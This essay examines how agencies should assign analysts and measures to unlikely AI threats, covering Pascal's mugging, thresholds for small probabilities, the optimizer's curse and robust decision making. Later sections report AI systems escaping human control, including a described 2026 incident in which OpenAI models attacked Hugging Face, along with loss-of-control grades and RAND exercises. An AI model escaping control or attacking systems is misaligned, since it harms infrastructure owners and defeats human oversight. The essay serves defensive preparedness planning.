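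Choosing projects in order from best to worst can miss the best overall plan. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, the first of three disasters is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, yet the best overall plan is to prevent only the second and third. Many small dangers can also crowd out a big one, because the costs of dealing with them add up.

Using what they call rough numbers, they applied their method to seven dangers: a deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing any one of these would be worth the cost if considered on its own. If society is moderately averse to large losses, it should prevent all of them except earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. If it is more averse, it should prevent the climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. What to prevent therefore depends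 partly on a value judgement that no intelligence report could settle.

Martin and Pindyck point out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fine for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, and nine analysts are certainly a small project. Their result applies much more directly to Jones's 15.8% of GDP, because a country that also accepted similar calculations for pandemics, nuclear war and the climate would have little income left for anything else.

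An agency has a similar problem for a different reason: its staff is limited. If it faced ten separate AI threats, each exactly like the blackout, and judged them one at a time, it would assign nine analysts to each, or ninety in all. An agency with a hundred analysts would have ten left for ransomware and everything else. It would be wrong to keep assuming that each person taken off ransomware costs only $2 million, because the last few analysts left on it would be doing the most valuable work.

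If the agency can spare only twenty people for the ten threats, it should put two on each. One more analyst on any of them would then be worth about $4.1 million, which becomes the new opportunity cost. An eleventh threat of the same kind would need a probability of about 0.4%, twice the original break-even figure, to deserve its first analyst. This partly answers the objection that the list of possible threats has no end. As the list grows, each new threat has to meet a higher standard, and an agency that compares them all at once will assign no analysts to most of them. The agency has to make that comparison in one place, because ten offices that each assessed only their own threat could all honestly report that it deserves nine analysts, and together they would request ninety people when only twenty are available.

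### Work that counts against several threats

So far every analyst has worked on either ransomware or the blackout. Many could help with both, for example by writing plans for running a hospital or a water system without its usual software.

The value of this work is the sum of the harm it averts from each threat. Suppose an analyst who writes recovery plans averts $1.6 million of harm from ransomware, compared with $2 million for a specialist. The same plans are half as effective against the blackout as dedicated work, so they avert another $2.5 million of expected harm if the probability of the blackout is 0.5%. The total of $4.1 million is less than the $5 million from the first dedicated blackout analyst, but more than double what the ransomware specialist achieves.

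Shared work has the greatest advantage when nobody trusts the probability estimate. If the blackout turns out to be impossible, the agency has wasted $2 million on a dedicated analyst but only $0.4 million on a recovery planner. The break-even probability is 0.2% for the analyst and 0.08% for the planner. People who put the chance of a blackout at 0.5% and people who put it at 0.1% can therefore agree to hire the planner.

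Shulman and Thornley note that their proposed measures against engineered pandemics would be worth the money even if they only prevented pandemics about as bad as Covid-19. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics of that size have occurred roughly once a century, so this calculation doesn't require guessing the probability of something unprecedented. The same measures would also protect against a far worse engineered disease at no extra cost.

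Martin and Pindyck also treat nuclear and biological terrorism as a single danger if one policy would prevent both, giving them a combined probability and comparing that danger with a single cost. Mueller and Stewart prefer the FBI to body scanners partly because its agents deal with every kind of terrorism and can move quickly when the threat changes, whereas a scanner can only detect things that passengers carry onto aircraft.

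An agency should still check that the shared work helps against the unlikely threat. Agencies can easily relabel an ordinary cybersecurity budget as preparation for AGI, and a hospital's recovery plan will be of limited use against an AI system that also attacks the recovery. Some work matters only if people lose control of such a system, such as deciding who has the authority to shut down a data centre. That work doesn't also protect against ransomware, so it has to pass the break-even test on its own.

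## When the probability is tiny or unknown

The break-even test can be exploited because the probability required to justify an analyst falls as the claimed harm grows. In the invented example, a blackout that would do $1 trillion of harm justifies a first analyst if its probability is at least 0.2%. For a disaster a thousand times worse, one in 500,000 is enough if an analyst could avert the same fraction of the harm. Anybody can make a disaster sound bigger, and no evidence about AI can distinguish a probability of one in 500,000 from one in 50 million. An agency that applies the test literally could therefore assign most of its analysts to whichever threats are described as most catastrophic.

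### Pascal's mugging

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if the listener refuses. The arrows are shorthand for huge numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. The listener thinks the threat is almost certainly a lie. But it takes only a few symbols to write such a number, so the stakes can grow much faster than any reasonable probability shrinks, and multiplying the two favours paying. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he worried that an AI system built to follow the calculation would, and he had no satisfactory solution.

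*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the man would repay ten times the wallet's contents. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the expected gain is about 100, so he hands it over.

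Agencies should remember Pascal's early reply to the mugger. Someone who raises the claimed harm from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion has described a different event, usually a less likely one, and has to estimate its probability afresh. Many inflated claims fail here, because the mugging works only when the stakes grow faster than the probability falls.

### What it costs to refuse

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of refusing the mugger has unwelcome consequences, including rejecting expected value when probabilities are tiny. They imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%, then for one worth 100 years at about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, because it multiplies the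 years by ten and cuts the probability by only a tenth of one per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every swap reckless, though most other philosophers say fanatical. Such a person would give up any certain good for a minuscule chance of something sufficiently better. Someone who stops swapping is timid, because at some point they refuse a tiny drop in probability no matter how much the devil adds to the prize. The only way to avoid being either is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. The same problem arises for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

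Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, though it sounds like common sense, can have implausible implications. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A plainly better version saves 10,000 lives instead, except that in one of every hundred successes it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 in the bad case. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and saves nobody in the bad case. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, even though every step was an obvious improvement.

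*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the fanatical conclusion. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the person, but doesn't trust it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

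That is a good reason to distrust a minister's feeling that 1% is nothing, but a weaker reason to give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving far more. Fanaticism also has logical problems. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes how a fanatic who holds another plausible principle can end up paying $50 to keep a gamble they could have kept for nothing. She finds the debate inconclusive.

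An agency can act before philosophers settle how to treat tiny probabilities, because the harms it is responsible for have an upper limit. Suppose the worst possible event kills all 340 million Americans, and each life is valued at $10 million, the figure Jones used. The harm is $3,400 trillion. If the first analyst-year would avert 0.1% of that, as in the blackout example, it breaks even at a probability of about one in 1.7 million. Below that probability, no scenario involving only American deaths can justify the analyst. Counting trillions of possible future people would raise the limit so far that even minuscule probabilities could justify the spending. Whether a government should count them is a serious moral question, but an intelligence agency shouldn't settle it in a staffing request.

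### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Monton (2019) argues for this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, because people who always maximise expected utility can end up ruined for no good reason. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000 as early as 1777, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance that he will die within a day, which mortality tables put at about that level.

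American regulators have often used one in a million as the cut-off for the added cancer risk from a chemical, which is a hundredth of Buffon's threshold. Both figures are only conventions. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) ask, as an earlier critic did, why we should ignore a risk of 1.0 in a million but act on one of 1.00001 in a million.

Blurring the threshold would answer that complaint, but what falls below it would still depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of them must occur. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that anyone who ignores improbable states will act differently depending on how someone describes the world. An analyst could split the 0.5% chance of a blackout into 100 equally likely scenarios, each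 with its own culprit and method. Each scenario would have a one in 20,000 chance, so Buffon would ignore them all.

Small risks also add up across people. If everyone in the United States faced a one in a million risk of death, and every town judged that risk too small to consider, about 340 people would die. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the threshold makes sense only when applied to all the risks a whole population faces over time. But nobody can calculate that combined risk, so the rule doesn't save effort, which was its appeal.

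They also describe two paints for a playground, identical except that one adds a tiny risk of cancer. Under a strict threshold, the paints count as equally good, though anyone would choose the safer one. Beckstead and Thomas suggest fixing this by setting aside the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range and using them only to break ties. This works for the paint and the pack of cards, but it is still timid and has all the problems of timidity.

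Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a more modest case for thresholds, based on the limits of evidence. If nothing an analyst could learn would distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero, an estimate of one in a billion conveys little information. On this basis, an agency can use a threshold to sort a long list of proposals quickly, provided it applies the threshold to whole threats rather than to separate pathways and reopens the question when evidence arrives.

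### When the average has no limit

A threshold for ignoring small probabilities helps little if the harm has no clear upper limit. Suppose a threat has a 0.5% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and each tenfold larger harm is only five times less likely. The $1 trillion outcome adds $5 billion to the expected loss, the $10 trillion outcome adds $10 billion, the $100 trillion outcome adds $20 billion, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes become rarer this slowly. If each tenfold larger harm were 20 times less likely instead, each addition would be half the previous one and the total would never reach $10 billion.

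The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 2009 that limited data can make an expected value unbounded, even without outlandish assumptions. His paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts with people judging from a limited record how much their future standard of living could vary. They can't rule out that it varies far more than the record suggests, so they must give extreme outcomes more weight than a bell curve would. Weitzman then assumes, as economists often do, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit. If the dollar's value is inversely proportional to the square of their consumption, it is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and a million times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a thousandth of what it was.

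Together, these assumptions make the expected value of a little extra future consumption infinite, which implies that society should sacrifice almost everything today to provide it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem, but he didn't recommend the sacrifice. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe depends heavily on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be, and that this choice is hard to see in most analyses.

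William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but showed that the expected loss is infinite only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If there is any limit to how bad things can get, the expected loss is finite. People accept small risks of death for modest gains every time they drive to the shops, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. Nordhaus also stressed that societies can learn that a danger is worse than they thought and respond before the catastrophe is complete.

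The point about a floor also applies to AI, but the point about learning applies only to slow threats. Governments have decades to notice that the climate is warming faster than expected, but might have days to notice that an AI system has escaped control. Even so, an infinite expected loss wouldn't help a planner choose between pandemics, nuclear war and AI, because all three could have one. The agency needs to know how much of each tail risk an analyst could remove.

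### Why the most alarming estimate is probably too high

Ranking threats introduces an error even when every harm is finite and every analyst is honest. James Smith and Robert Winkler described it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because random error probably helped make that estimate the highest.

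The curse is worse when there are many options and the estimates are noisy, and both are true of speculative AI threats. Suppose an agency compares 100 threats that are equally important, and its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The threat at the top of the list will typically look about 100,000 times as important as it is. The analysts who write papers on a threat also tend to be the ones who think it is large, which makes the overestimate worse.

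The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agency would have believed without it. Give a typical threat an importance of 1, and measure importance in powers of ten (log10), so that 10 scores 1 and 1,000 scores 3. Suppose the true scores of threats have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of threats between a tenth and ten times the typical importance. An analyst now estimates that a new threat has an importance of 1,000, with an error whose standard deviation is 2 on the same scale. If both distributions are bell curves, the corrected score is

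3 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.6,

and 10^0.6 is about 4. The threat that looked a thousand times as important as usual is probably about four times as important.

| Standard deviation of the error | Typical size of the error | Corrected median | Corrected average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | A factor of 3 | 250 | 430 |
| 1 | A factor of 10 | 32 | 120 |
| 2 | A factor of 100 | 4 | 33 |

The average exceeds the median because the threat still has a small chance of being enormous. Expected loss is an average, so 33 is the figure to use when assigning analysts. The average before anyone made an estimate was 14, so the alarming report should slightly more than double the agency's concern. A better-understood threat with an estimate of only 100 and an error of 0.5 corrects to a median of 40 and an average of 68, so the agency should give it priority.

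This correction also raises low estimates, so it is fair to both sides of the argument about AI. A threat that an analyst rates at a thousandth of the usual importance, with the same error of 2, corrects to a median of about a quarter of the usual importance. The correction's weak point is its assumption about what threats are normally like. If AI threats don't resemble those an agency has dealt with before, their true importance may vary far more than assumed, and a high estimate deserves more belief. Agencies can't check the assumption against past AI catastrophes because nobody has a list of them.

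### Deciding without a probability

Some officials will say that any probability for these threats is invented and that they would rather decide without one. Several rules allow this.

Under maximin, the agency compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome is a year in which the blackout and the ransomware attacks both happen. In that year, the first blackout analyst would avert $1 billion of harm, and an analyst on ransomware only $2.5 million. The agency would therefore move analysts to the blackout until one more would avert the same harm on either threat. That takes about 60 analysts, or somewhat fewer if ransomware work becomes more valuable as people leave it. The answer is the same whether the blackout has a chance of one in ten or one in a billion. An agency using maximin would therefore give in to the mugger, because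 anyone who can imagine a worse disaster can claim the 60 analysts for it.

The economist John Harsanyi made a similar complaint in the 1970s. A follower of maximin who has a bad job in New York would turn down a good one in Chicago, because the plane might crash on the way. Harsanyi was attacking the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin, but Rawls thought the rule reasonable only when people have no good basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the safe minimum, and face alternatives that could turn out intolerably. An agency does not meet the second condition, because it also has to care about lesser threats such as ransomware attacks on hospitals.

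Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has proposed a milder rule. He rejects the strong precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until someone proves it safe, because precautions carry risks of their own and so the principle would forbid them too. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he argues that governments should still take special care over catastrophic worst cases, even when they can't assign them reliable probabilities. One of his reasons is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits after they have left office. He also wants officials to consider what the precautions cost and whether cheaper ones would do.

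Under Sunstein's rule, an agency would buy some protection against the blackout, starting with the cheap measures, without first demanding a firm probability. That is sensible, but the rule doesn't specify how many analysts to assign, or which of two catastrophes to prepare for when the agency can afford to prepare for only one. Officials also still have to judge probability when they decide which worst cases are plausible enough to count.

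Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and change it until it does tolerably well in most of them. They often measure how badly a plan does in each future by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. The blackout example is small enough to work through by hand, using the lowest, middle and highest probabilities from the original estimate.

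| Analysts on the blackout | Regret if p is 0.03% | Regret if p is 0.5% | Regret if p is 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $12 million | $706 million |
| 9 | $16 million | $0 | $250 million |
| 22 | $41 million | $11 million | $39 million |
| 37 | $71 million | $37 million | $0 |

An agency that wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret would choose 22 analysts. It wouldn't have to say which probability was right, and it would do reasonably well in all three cases. But it would have to choose the range of probabilities, and an alarmist could still influence the result by stretching the top of that range. Adding 50%, for example, would raise the answer to 37 analysts. The method also requires a model of how each plan would perform, which takes a lot of work to build and can't include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

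This method is probably best for improving the options rather than picking one. The table shows that the nine-analyst plan fails badly only if p is high, so a better plan might start with nine analysts and be able to add more quickly. The method also strengthens the case for the analyst who writes recovery plans for hospitals and water systems, because that work is useful in every column.

### The one percent doctrine

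The best-known case of mishandling a small probability is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind named in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In November 2001, officials briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

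People who defend planning for unlikely threats avoid Cheney's mistake of treating a 1% chance as a certainty if they multiply the harm by its probability, though they are sometimes accused of repeating it. At a probability of 1%, the rule for assigning analysts puts 16 people on the blackout. An agency that treated the same 1% as a certainty would assign 62. The error is far more serious for expensive measures. A $50 billion programme that would halve the harm from the blackout is worth its cost only if the blackout has a probability of at least 10%. At 1%, the government would be paying ten times too much, but under Cheney's rule it would judge the programme to be worth far more than its cost.

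The doctrine also contradicts itself. Invading a country surely carried at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a government that treated that disaster as certain too would have to both invade and not invade.

Suskind presents the doctrine as a guide to much of what the Bush administration did afterwards, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the war is a poor test of how governments handle small probabilities, because the intelligence agencies didn't describe Iraq's weapons as a 1% possibility. In their October 2002 estimate, they stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion, and a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. On this evidence, the agencies failed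 by giving a high probability to something false. Historians also still disagree about how much the weapons mattered to the decision to invade, compared with the administration's other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein removed.

Iraq does show the danger of a rule that fixes the response regardless of the analysis. If a 1% chance is enough to act, officials have little reason to ask whether the figure is really 2% or 90%, and they lose interest in evidence that might lower it. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active weapons programmes when they had to leave the following March. Their work cost very little compared with the war, and more of it could have changed the decision. Iraq is therefore evidence against taking drastic, irreversible action on a weak case, but not against paying people to investigate one. An American president who treated a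 1% chance of a Chinese AI "wonder weapon" as a certainty might order a preventive attack, when the proportionate response would be to have analysts investigate.

### Which AI threats are this unlikely

Most of the AI threats that agencies argue about are too probable for this philosophy to matter. Published estimates mostly lie between 0.1% and 10% or higher, and institutions plan for risks of that size all the time. European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. That is a probability of 0.5%, the same as the blackout. The Netherlands long built the sea defences of its most crowded region to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that societies routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks, and argues that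 nobody should use Pascal's mugging as an objection to acting on anything at least that likely. Even the lowest estimate for the blackout, 0.03%, is above Buffon's threshold.

The sceptics' best reply is that a probability in the insurable range may not belong there. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which someone assigns a probability of 1% or so to a bold claim, offers little new evidence for it, and relies on the enormous stakes to make the case. An insurer gets 0.5% from long records of claims, but an analyst who chooses 0.5% because anything lower would sound arrogant has a figure no better than the mugger's. Analysts should be able to say what evidence produced their estimate and what would lower it. They can do this for the blackout but mostly can't for the permanent loss of human control,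 although the attack on Hugging Face gives them some evidence about the early stages of such a loss.

The probability can also be tiny because one analyst's work is unlikely to prevent the disaster. The blackout has a 0.5% chance, but the first analyst-year averts only 0.1% of the harm. If that means a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the whole disaster, the chance that the analyst's year makes the difference is one in 200,000. Someone might call acting on those odds a Pascal's mugging too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging argues that the case for reducing existential risks is much like the case for voting, where one person's effort seldom decides the outcome but many people's efforts together do. The comparison suits an agency well, since it makes hundreds of such assignments and can expect some of them to matter.

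It suits some other arguments much less well. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub argues for a free pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act could alter it. A proposal for planning time has the same form if it depends on counting trillions of people who don't yet exist and on a chance of success that nobody could ever measure. An official who receives such a proposal can leave the future people out of the calculation, ask what the analyst would do in the first month, and see whether the case is still convincing.

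## Choosing what the planning time is spent on

An agency that has assigned nine analysts to a threat still has to decide how they will spend the year. They can watch for signs of the threat, rehearse a response in an exercise, write response plans, arrange a hedge (a measure that limits the harm if the threat proves real), or prepare the government to commit to a large programme. These options are listed roughly in order of how expensive and hard to undo they are, starting with the least. An analyst who watches a threat can move to another subject next week, but a large programme is hard to cancel because it has contracts, staff and supporters in Congress. By the time anyone wants to cancel it, it may also have alarmed a rival government.

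### What probability each measure needs

Every measure has its own break-even probability. If C is its cost, V is what it is worth when the threat never arrives, D is the harm the threat would do, and f is the fraction of that harm the measure would avert, then the measure is worth having when the probability is above

(C − V) / (D × f).

The table applies this to the invented blackout, which would do $1 trillion of harm. All the figures are also invented and are for one year.

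| Measure | Cost | Worth if there is no blackout | Harm averted if there is one | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two analysts who watch for signs | $10 million | Nothing | $50 billion on average | 0.02% |
| An exercise | $3 million | $1 million | $1 billion on average | 0.2% |
| A recovery planner | $2 million | $1.6 million | $0.5 billion | 0.08% |
| Spare transformers and manual controls | $1 billion | $400 million | $100 billion | 0.6% |
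| A large defence programme | $50 billion | Nothing | $500 billion | 10% |

At the original estimate of 0.5%, the agency should take only the first three measures. At the lowest estimate, 0.03%, it should only monitor the threat. The large programme isn't worth its cost even at the highest estimate, 8%.

Watching compares so well with the other options because it lets the agency put off the expensive decision. The two analysts cost only $4 million and avert no harm themselves. But suppose that in half of the cases where the blackout is coming, they notice early enough for the government to install the transformers first. Suppose also that each year has a 1% chance of a false alarm that leads the government to spend a net $600 million on transformers it didn't need. False alarms then add $6 million to the expected cost, which is more than the cost of the analysts.

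The result depends almost entirely on how often warning signs would appear in time. If they would do so in only one case in 50, the break-even probability for watching rises from 0.02% to 0.5%. An agency that expects slow and visible progress should put most of its effort into watching. One that expects a sudden jump inside a company should give more weight to measures that work without warning, such as the recovery plans.

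Even if the threat never arrives, the watchers will have learned a good deal about current AI models, a benefit left out of the table. People who take part in an exercise meet each other and learn who has the authority to do what. But the value of an exercise is unusually uncertain. The table is based on the assumption that half of all exercises lead someone to change a plan. An exercise that changes no plan prevents no harm, so it couldn't be justified as preparation for the blackout, however likely the blackout was.

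Recovery plans are worthwhile at a lower probability of the blackout than exercises are, because their benefit against ransomware nearly covers their cost. A plan that helps only against the blackout has to justify its full cost by the blackout harm it averts. If such a plan takes one analyst-year and averts $1 billion of that harm, twice as much as the recovery planner does, it breaks even when the probability of the blackout is 0.2%.

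Hedges vary most in how useful they are if the scenario they were bought for never happens. Spare electrical transformers are useful after storms, and new encryption protects against more than one kind of codebreaker, but a stockpile that serves a single scenario may be worth nothing. A hedge that lasts for years could prove useful in any of them, so it can be worth buying at a lower annual probability than the table suggests.

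### Exercises

RAND's exercises on AGI use a method that Roger Molander and his colleagues at RAND used in the 1990s for their "Day After" exercises, on nuclear proliferation and later on attacks through computer networks. The players deal with a crisis set some years in the future. The organisers then bring them back to the present and ask them to list what the government should do now to prevent that crisis or make it less damaging.

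The "Day After AGI" exercises put players in the role of the president's most senior national security advisers. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which cyberattacks hit American infrastructure and nobody knows at first whether they came from a foreign government or from AI systems that no one controls.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on which of these explanations they believed. A government can threaten to retaliate against another government, but threats do nothing to an AI system that acts for nobody, and in that case the foreign government might be another victim whose help is needed. RAND concluded that the United States should be able to analyse an AI incident quickly and keep essential services running in the meantime, and that it should agree plans and lines of communication before any crisis.

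The players knew they had come to discuss AGI, so they probably suspected an uncontrolled AI system much sooner than real officials would. A scenario that hides the attacker will also make identifying the attacker look like the central problem. The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how a real crisis would unfold, and no evidence about how likely one is. These objections only slightly weaken the recommendations, because fast analysis and working hospitals would be useful no matter who the attacker was.

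Other exercises deal with more immediate threats. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, April 2026) describes the second in a series at the Pentagon, where officers and company representatives worked through the use of AI to defend networks and looked for policy gaps that hinder this. An attack on those networks is more likely than a robot insurgency, and many of the same people would have to respond to both.

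Participants in the scenario workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada considered a range of AI futures instead of one crisis. This is a good way to spot a plan that works only if AI develops in one particular way. But planners need a timed crisis exercise to discover problems such as two departments each expecting the other to call the company whose model has escaped.

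### Response plans

Two sets of proposals cover what government plans should contain. Wasil, Smith and colleagues wrote *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) when an AI system breaking out of a test was still hypothetical. They chose three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they examined how well the federal government could detect the problem and respond, and proposed ways to fill the gaps.

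The paper is now mostly of historical interest, because a mild version of its first scenario happened in July 2026, but its approach was sound. Planners who start with "How would we find out?" will notice a weakness that most plans overlook, which is that the company will usually know first. OpenAI failed to notice for days that its models were attacking Hugging Face, so in that case even the company was a poor source of warning.

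Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that people use the term "loss of control" for very different events. Their *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) proposes three grades, based on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. A *deviation* is an incident that falls short of serious national harm. *Bounded* loss of control is severe, but people can eventually contain it. *Strict* loss of control is severe and permanent. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation, since the company repaired the damage.

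These grades would have made the survey question about AI "outside human control" much clearer. An agency can also write a different plan for each grade. A deviation might need only an incident report and a repair, while the plan for bounded loss of control has to cover whom to call and what to switch off. For strict loss of control, a plan for the aftermath would be useless, so all of the effort has to go into prevention.

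Most of the practical advice in the playbook concerns where organisations use AI systems, what tools and resources the systems have, and what they can do without asking permission. Stix and colleagues argue that governments can control these things now, before researchers know how to tell whether a model has dangerous goals. They also want governments to analyse possible threats, set rules for deployment and prepare for emergencies.

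A defence ministry could start by listing every AI system that can send commands to equipment and naming a person who can disconnect each one. The list would be useful even if loss of control never happens, because a human hacker who hijacks one of these systems can use whatever permissions it has. However, a ministry that limits its AI systems' permissions gives up some speed, so it will be under pressure to loosen the limits if a rival has none.

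### What Congress has asked the Pentagon to do

The best documented attempt to organise this kind of work is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Senator Mike Rounds proposed it as an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in a U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025). House and Senate negotiators put a version in the annual defence act under its current name, as DefenseScoop reported in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. It became Section 1535 of the act for the 2026 fiscal year.

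According to the text AGORA reproduces, the committee has two leaders, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the country's second-highest military officer, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and of the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence, the comptroller, and the department's chief AI officer. The committee has 13 named officials in total, and the Secretary of Defense can add others.

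The committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach AGI;
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time periods;
- assess what adversaries might do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
- work out how advanced AI in the department's own networks would affect commanders;
- develop a strategy for adopting such systems that covers people's ability to override them, and what the work will cost;
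- analyse the threat from adversaries who use advanced AI, and develop options for defending against it.

The Secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The arrangement ends on 31 December 2027.

A committee of this rank needn't be an extravagant use of leaders' time. In the running example, an analyst's hour is worth about $1,100 on ransomware, and a minister's might be worth twenty times that. If the same applies to these 13 officials, four two-hour meetings a year would take up about $2.3 million worth of their time, slightly more than the value of one analyst's year. The bigger weakness is that Section 1535 provides no staff or budget. The members all have demanding jobs, so somebody else will have to do the analysis.

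It is unclear whether the committee exists. There appears to be no public report that the Pentagon set it up by the deadline or that it has met since. The department does much of its work without publicity, so it may have done both. The public part of the January report should settle the question, and the absence of a report would also be evidence.

### The Banks letter and the Harrigan amendment

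In early March 2026, before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth suggesting what the committee should study. *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (Axios, 2026) called the committee "nascent". The letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), covers six subjects: China's progress at the frontier of AI, its leaders' beliefs about advanced AI, the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself, the security practices of Chinese developers, ways to sabotage American AI development, and the detection of secret AI projects. Banks also asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

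The letter is more useful to an analyst than the law because many of its questions can be answered. Banks asked how well the department can predict a Chinese model's abilities before its release, which anyone can check by writing down predictions and comparing them with the released model. He asked which physical signs of secret projects to track, and suggested power use, cooling, chip shipments and building layouts. He also wanted the committee to set requirements for intelligence collection, without which two analysts watching for signs may have only the news to look at.

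However, nearly everything on the list concerns China. An agency that worked through it all would know much more about Chinese laboratories but hardly anything about what to do if an American company lost control of a model, as one did four months later.

Representative Pat Harrigan's amendment to the next year's defence bill went much further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would create the AGI Preparedness Initiative under the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and includes every kind of measure in the table above. A permanent analytical cell would follow Chinese and other foreign AI programmes and write a classified assessment at least once a year. War games and tabletop exercises would be followed by plans for how the department would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in a crisis. A classified research programme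 would develop countermeasures to adversaries' military AI. On a large programme, the office would only "assess the value" of a secure, centralised project to build AGI.

That is a sensible way to treat the most expensive option, although even studying such a project could worry Beijing. Under Harrigan's proposal, the office would also have to write response plans for the scenarios it had rehearsed, identify gaps in the department's powers and staff, and prepare within a year to update the military's contingency plans with what it had learned.

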